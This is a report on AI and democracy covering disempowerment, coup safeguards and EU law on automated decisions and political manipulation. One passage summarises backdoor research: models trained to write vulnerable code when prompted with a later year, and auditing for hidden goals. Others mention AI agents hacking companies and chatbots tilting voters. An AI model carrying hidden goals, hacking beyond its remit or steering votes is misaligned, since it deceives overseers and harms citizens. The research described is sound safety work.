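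### Could voters stop it in time?

While the state still needs its citizens, they could use their votes to write protections into law before their bargaining power declines. This seems the best reason for optimism about the slow scenario, because it requires only that people look after their own interests.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that the change would be hard to recognise, since growth and better services would hide it. Every protection would also put a country at a disadvantage. If it kept people in jobs AI could do better, it would fall behind its rivals, and pressure to drop the protection would grow as the gap widened. Drago and Laine add that politics is slow. If a society recognises that full automation is coming and then goes through it within one election cycle, it may have no time to respond.

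Voters who are no longer economically necessary may still have influence. Most pensioners no longer work, yet politicians in many rich democracies hardly dare to touch their benefits, because pensioners vote in large numbers. This suggests that votes give people some power even when their work isn't needed. Pensioners, however, can rely on working relatives and neighbours, and on children serving as soldiers, to help enforce their votes. If the whole population were economically unnecessary, it would have nobody else to do this.

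Law and ownership could spread the gains. Everyone might hold a stake in AI companies, directly or through a public fund. Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital is not enough to keep power while technology drives rapid growth. Millidge's example is the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

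Alaska is a small example of a government that depends little on its residents for revenue. It has no income tax, has lived largely on oil, and has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half. The cut was unpopular, Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and the winner had promised to restore full payments. Residents who paid the state little could still punish a politician who cut their dividend, partly because federal courts and a federal army backed their elections. That backing would not help if the federal government were the problem.

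Automation may also be slower or less complete than the scenario assumes. Drago and Laine expected a gradual change, with years in which people working with AI would outperform AI alone. Their example in 2025 was a coding tool that kept the programmer in charge. AI agents have since taken over much of that work, which makes a long transition look less certain, at least for office jobs. Slow progress in robotics could still delay the automation of physical work. Slow automation would give voters more time, but partial automation might be enough to remove some of the threats they can make, as the strike example showed.

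*The Intelligence Curse* disputes the view that AI will make everyone so rich that none of this matters. It argues that neither greed nor competition between states stops at a certain level of wealth, and that people without power stay comfortable only as long as the powerful allow it. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers a world of abundance and unprecedented freedom possible, and treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome that would be very bad. Taking both scenarios seriously is sensible on the present evidence, since nobody has a reliable method for estimating their probability.

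### The proposed safeguards

| Work | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Measure human influence; require human oversight; tax AI revenue; build faster democratic processes and AI delegates that speak for individuals |
| Drago and Laine | Prevent AI catastrophes with defensive technology; spread AI widely and build tools that keep people useful; strengthen democratic institutions |
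| Davidson and colleagues | Make AI systems refuse to help with coups; audit them for hidden loyalties; share access to the best systems; buy critical systems from several suppliers |

The evidence is best for strengthening institutions. In Brazil, oil money helped incumbents most where institutions were weak, and Norway had strong institutions before it found oil. Drago and Laine propose campaign finance reform, tougher anti-corruption laws, and courts and legislatures fast enough to keep up with a government that uses AI. These reforms would be worth having even if neither scenario came true. But the evidence comes from oil, and from places where people still did the work of the state.

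Researchers have begun to test audits for hidden loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert weaknesses if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A year later, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, and the one that failed could talk to the model but not inspect it or its training data.

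An auditor checking a government's AI system therefore needs access to the inside of the system and to its training records, which the supplier may not want to give. The test was also easier than a real audit, because the teams knew that something was wrong and the people who hid the goal had not spent years making it hard to find.

Many states divide their armed forces, police and intelligence services so that no single commander controls them all. Buying AI from several suppliers follows the same principle. Separate systems could check each other, but not if they learned from the same data or the same parent model, even if different companies built them. Wide access would also give criminals and terrorists powerful AI, so Drago and Laine put defences against AI-made pandemics and cyberattacks first. They fear that a catastrophe would lead frightened governments to put all advanced AI under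 one authority, which would make a seizure of power easier.

Evidence for the other proposals is weaker. Human oversight often fails when officials lack the time or the incentive to disagree with a machine. AI delegates would have the same problems as digital twins. Their errors would differ between groups, for example, and their supplier could retrain them. Tools that keep people useful may work for some years, but Drago and Laine concede that this is not a permanent solution, and companies will choose full automation if it costs less.

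Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. Davidson and colleagues are more hopeful about preventing coups. They propose specific safeguards that even powerful people have a reason to support now, since few can be sure that they would be the ones in control. But the safeguards have to be in place before armies and ministries come to rely on AI. European law already includes some modest ones, such as human oversight of automated decisions and limits on political manipulation.

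## European law on automated decisions and political manipulation

The European Union probably has more legal safeguards against AI in government than any other jurisdiction. Three hypothetical cases illustrate what these safeguards cover: a ministry lets an AI system refuse benefits and award public contracts on its own, a government replaces a public consultation with predicted opinions, and a chatbot steers voters before an election.

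Some of the protection does not apply yet. The AI Act became law in 2024, but its rules take effect in stages, and in July 2026 the EU postponed some of the most important ones. The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to technical standards and national supervisors that were not ready.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
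| Limits on fully automated decisions (Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law) | Applies since May 2018 |
| Ban on harmful manipulation by AI (AI Act, Article 5) | Applies since February 2025 |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models | Apply since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Political advertising regulation | Applies since October 2025 |
| Duty to tell people they are talking to an AI | Applies since August 2026 |
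| Rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including human oversight (AI Act, Article 14) | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |

### An AI that refuses benefits

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It covers simple formulas as well as AI, so it would apply to a system like Robodebt.

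The leading case is the EU Court of Justice's *Case C‑634/21* (2023). A bank had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA would not tell her how it weighted her data, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that the score itself was the decision, because a poor one led banks to refuse in almost all cases. It also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban in principle that applies even if the person never invokes it.

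The ban has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A government with a majority in parliament can therefore legalise automated benefit decisions. But the Court held that such a law must at least let people ask for a human to intervene, give their side and challenge the result.

People need to know how a system reached a decision in order to challenge it. In a second case, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU ruled that the customer was entitled to learn which data the system had used and how, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result could help. A family refused housing support, for example, might learn that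 they would have qualified with an income €200 lower, and could then check whether the ministry had their income right. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, a court or regulator sees it and decides how much to pass on.

The AI Act will add duties for the ministry and its supplier. Systems that public authorities use to grant, refuse or reclaim essential benefits are high-risk under the Act, which means they are legal but must meet standards for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties start on 2 December 2027. A ministry that puts a system into service a month earlier has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly before then. In the meantime, people would depend mainly on the GDPR and national law.

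### An AI that awards contracts

A company that loses a public contract because of an AI system has much less protection. Article 22 covers only individuals, so it would help a self-employed plumber but not a construction firm. The high-risk list does not mention public tenders. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also leave out systems that assess companies' claims for reimbursement. Even if Albania were in the EU, neither rule would stop Diella from choosing between construction companies.

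Firms would have to rely on ordinary procurement law, which requires the authority to publish its criteria and give losing bidders reasons. For larger contracts, the authority must also wait at least ten days before signing, so that a losing bidder can ask for a review. These rules apply whether a person or a machine scored the bids, but they help only if the bidder can spot what went wrong.

### When an official only signs

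A ministry could try to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve every result, since the decision would no longer be "solely" automated. The SCHUFA judgment makes this harder, because the Court wanted to stop organisations from calling a score mere preparation when others "strongly" rely on it. The judgment was about a score that passed from one organisation to another, so it does not settle whether a ministry's own official should be treated like the bank, although that would seem natural. It also did not set a percentage above which reliance becomes too strong.

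The percentage of recommendations an official accepts might not show whether the official checks them. Suppose a system is right in 95 of 100 cases. An official who catches every mistake agrees with it 95 times, and one who never opens a file agrees 100 times. If the system improves to 99 correct cases, the totals become 99 and 100, and the two officials are almost impossible to tell apart. The ministry could test whether officials check the recommendations by mixing deliberately wrong ones in with the real ones and counting how many each official rejects. Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor the AI Act requires this.

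The Commission's draft guidelines are stricter about decisions that a person signs off. They state that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so a supplier can't avoid the high-risk class by adding a person to the process. A system is high-risk even if it only recommends a decision on unemployment benefits or only flags applications for a fraud check. Several AI agents that work together on a decision count as one system.

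The draft leaves a loophole for tools that prepare the file. It exempts a system that summarises medical reports for an official, provided the official also reviews the relevant information in the reports. But people use summaries to avoid reading reports. If the summary leaves out a diagnosis and the official doesn't check, the tool has in effect decided the case.

### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

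Article 14 of the AI Act will require suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, notice faults, overrule them and stop them. The design must also help those people remain aware that they may trust the system too much. Research gives little reason to think that this will be enough.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight and compared them with studies of how people use algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. The policies can also do harm by making a faulty system look safe and letting agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the person overseeing it.

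Newer experiments mostly support this. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one that was fair. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates of different ethnic groups. Without AI, people chose candidates from each group equally often. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates in up to 90 percent of cases.

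Training may not solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Each doctor worked on six cases with advice from a language model. Half got correct advice in every case, and the other half got wrong advice in three. The first group scored about 85 percent and the second about 73 percent.

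*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, reports three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Many could ask an AI for help. In the first experiment, access to the AI raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Money and feedback reduced this effect somewhat but did not remove it. Nothing serious was at stake in these puzzles, so officials who decide about a family's income may take more care.

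Some evidence is more encouraging. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some families. Staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones.

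The hotline staff could notice when a score did not fit because they had information about the call and the family's history. Many reviewers lack this kind of information, and an official who sees only the AI's summary and recommendation has nothing to compare them with.

Reviewers can also make a good system worse. Suppose an AI decides 10,000 applications and gets 100 wrong. An official reviews all of them, catches half of the mistakes, and wrongly overrules 1 percent of the correct decisions. The review fixes 50 cases and spoils 99. The more accurate the AI is, the more easily this happens, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more correct decisions to spoil. An official would do more good by spending the same hours on complaints and a random sample, which would leave time to gather fresh evidence.

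A human reviewer can still stop a system that has clearly failed, and can answer for a decision in court or in parliament. But Green would put the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works, and the public would review both. To follow this advice, the EU could use the extra time until December 2027 to require the test with deliberately wrong recommendations.

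### Predicted opinions in place of a consultation

No European rule deals specifically with predicted votes, where a government has a model predict what each citizen thinks of a plan, such as a new tax, instead of asking the public.

The main obstacle is the GDPR, which treats data that reveal political opinions as especially sensitive and prohibits processing them without a specific ground, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. From 2017, Austria's postal company used an algorithm to estimate people's likely party preferences from features such as age and address. One citizen, offended at being linked to a certain party, sued for €1,000. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a person can claim compensation even for a minor harm of this kind, but must show some harm beyond the breach itself.

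A government could get around this obstacle by predicting the opinions of types of voters from anonymous surveys, as Simulmatics did in 1960. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data. Even if the model used personal data, Article 22 would probably not apply, because it protects people from decisions about them as individuals, and a measure such as a new tax applies to everyone.

The AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to influence votes, but not if they only estimate them. The Commission's draft guidelines exclude from this class academic models of how people vote and opinion research that only informs the public or other interested parties. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) objects that campaigns use the same kind of analysis to target voters, and wants the rules to cover it when they do. Even that change would not affect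 a government that used predictions instead of asking people.

The law requires public consultation in some fields. For example, the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental rights, requires authorities to let people comment on projects such as large power plants and to take the comments into account. Predicting what people would have written would not meet this duty. But many other consultations are voluntary, so a government could drop them even without a model to replace them. A ban on using predicted opinions would therefore achieve little unless people also had a right to be consulted.

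### A chatbot that steers voters

Several rules apply to a chatbot that a political party runs to win votes. One of them, in force since 2 August 2026, requires providers to inform users that they are talking to an AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). This may not protect voters much, because the participants in the experiments by Hause Lin's team knew they were talking to an AI and still changed their views.

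The political advertising regulation has applied since 10 October 2025. It requires political advertisements to carry a label naming the sponsor. Advertisers may target people online with personal data only if those people provided the data themselves and agreed to this use. Advertisers may not profile people by political opinion. The regulation also covers messages that a party produces in-house, so a party's own chatbot probably falls under it. Google and Meta decided to stop carrying political advertisements in the EU because of these rules.

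From December 2027 the party's chatbot will also be a high-risk system, though the party may still use it. Point 8(b) of the AI Act's Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, covers AI "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum", or how people vote. The classification depends on the supplier's purpose, so the chatbot is high-risk even if it persuades nobody.

Because these rules depend on purpose, they are hard to apply to ordinary chatbots. The chatbots in the Dutch test favoured two parties, apparently without anyone intending it. Nobody sponsored the advice, so it was not advertising. The draft guidelines, as EPD quotes them, require that a system be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it".

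But the same draft exempts general-purpose chatbots only if they have sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice or giving only neutral information. EPD infers that a chatbot without such safeguards could count as a voting adviser and therefore as high-risk. It complains that the draft buries this point and doesn't make clear which safeguards would be enough. The Commission is due to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. If that version confirms EPD's reading, companies will have a strong reason to make their chatbots refuse to give voting advice, which would bring Europe closer to Brazil's ban without prohibiting such advice.

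A purpose-built voting aid is high-risk if it runs on AI. A fixed questionnaire like StemWijzer does not count as AI under the draft.

### Secret instructions and the harm threshold

A company might also secretly instruct its chatbot to favour a party. The AI Act's ban on manipulation could then apply, and the maximum fine for breaking it is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a regulator would have to show three things:

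- the system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- it materially distorted people's behaviour, or was meant to, so that they made a decision they would not otherwise have made
- this caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to

The last condition is hard to apply to elections. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, a summary by the law firm CMS, lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Someone who votes for another party because a chatbot misled them has usually suffered none of these. A regulator might argue that voters as a group were harmed, for instance if the new government then cut their pensions. But it would have to show that the chatbot contributed to the election result, which researchers have not yet managed for any chatbot.

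The ban also does not cover "lawful persuasion", as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* points out. This exception is necessary because without it the EU would have banned campaigning with AI. But someone could also use a chatbot to steer voters with true but one-sided facts and have a good defence. Accidental steering can fall outside both rules, since it involves no deceptive technique and is not intended to influence votes.

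The rules for general-purpose models come closer to covering it. Companies that make the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole, whether or not the companies intend any harm. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how. It lists four risks that companies must always examine: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The code describes manipulation as distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers, and mentions the danger to democratic processes.

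Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. The legal duty to deal with systemic risks applies to all of them, and following the code does not prove that a company has met that duty. The code lets each company propose its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a steady tilt of one or two percentage points towards a large party might never reach a company's threshold.

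### Who enforces the rules

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The first test of these powers concerns hacking rather than elections. The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other companies. By 6 December it was still assessing their replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If the Commission has trouble applying the Act to a hack, which leaves traces and a victim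 who complains, it will find it even harder to apply the Act to a slight political bias.

The July 2026 amendments also changed who supervises chatbots. If the same company makes both the chatbot and the model behind it, as with ChatGPT or Gemini, only the Commission's AI Office can enforce the AI Act against it. The office can enter business premises in the EU, question staff, order access to a system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover on a company that doesn't cooperate.

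National authorities can only ask the AI Office to act, and it has up to four months to say whether it will. If the Dutch authority had asked on the day it published its warning, the answer could have come almost four months after the vote. But a national regulator controlled by the governing party might act only against chatbots that favour the opposition, and a single European office is harder for one national government to control.

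### What constitutions and treaties add

Constitutional guarantees cover the most extreme step, replacing the vote itself. The European Convention on Human Rights requires free elections to the legislature at reasonable intervals and by secret ballot. Replacing ballots with predictions would conflict with the Convention, however accurate the predictions were. A system of digital twins that gave up secrecy, as Lavi suggests, would also conflict with the requirement for a secret ballot.

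In 2009, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the voting computers used in the 2005 federal election were unconstitutional, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge. A language model that estimated how 60 million people would vote could hardly meet that requirement.

In its judgments on the Maastricht and Lisbon treaties, the same court held that the right to vote protects citizens against a parliament that gives away so much power that their votes no longer decide much. Those cases were about transferring power to the EU. The reasoning might also apply to a parliament that left its decisions to AI agents, though this would be a new kind of case.

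The Convention's right to elections generally does not cover referendums, and it gives nobody a right to be consulted between elections. It also depends on independent judges, because a government that can choose its own judges may get a favourable ruling on its AI systems. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had decided a case with an unlawfully appointed judge on the bench.

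The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the Convention, has also drafted a treaty on AI. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign it, in September 2024, but it binds only those that ratify it. They must take measures against the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes. They must also take measures to protect people's ability to take part in public debate and form their opinions freely.

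That wording is broader than the AI Act's. It sets no threshold of harm and does not depend on what a supplier intended, so it could cover both accidental steering and predicted opinions. The treaty's main weakness is that each state chooses its own measures and may decide how far to apply the principles directly to private companies. States report to one another on what they have done. Citizens cannot take a government to the European Court of Human Rights for breaking the AI treaty, although they can for breaches of the European Convention on Human Rights.
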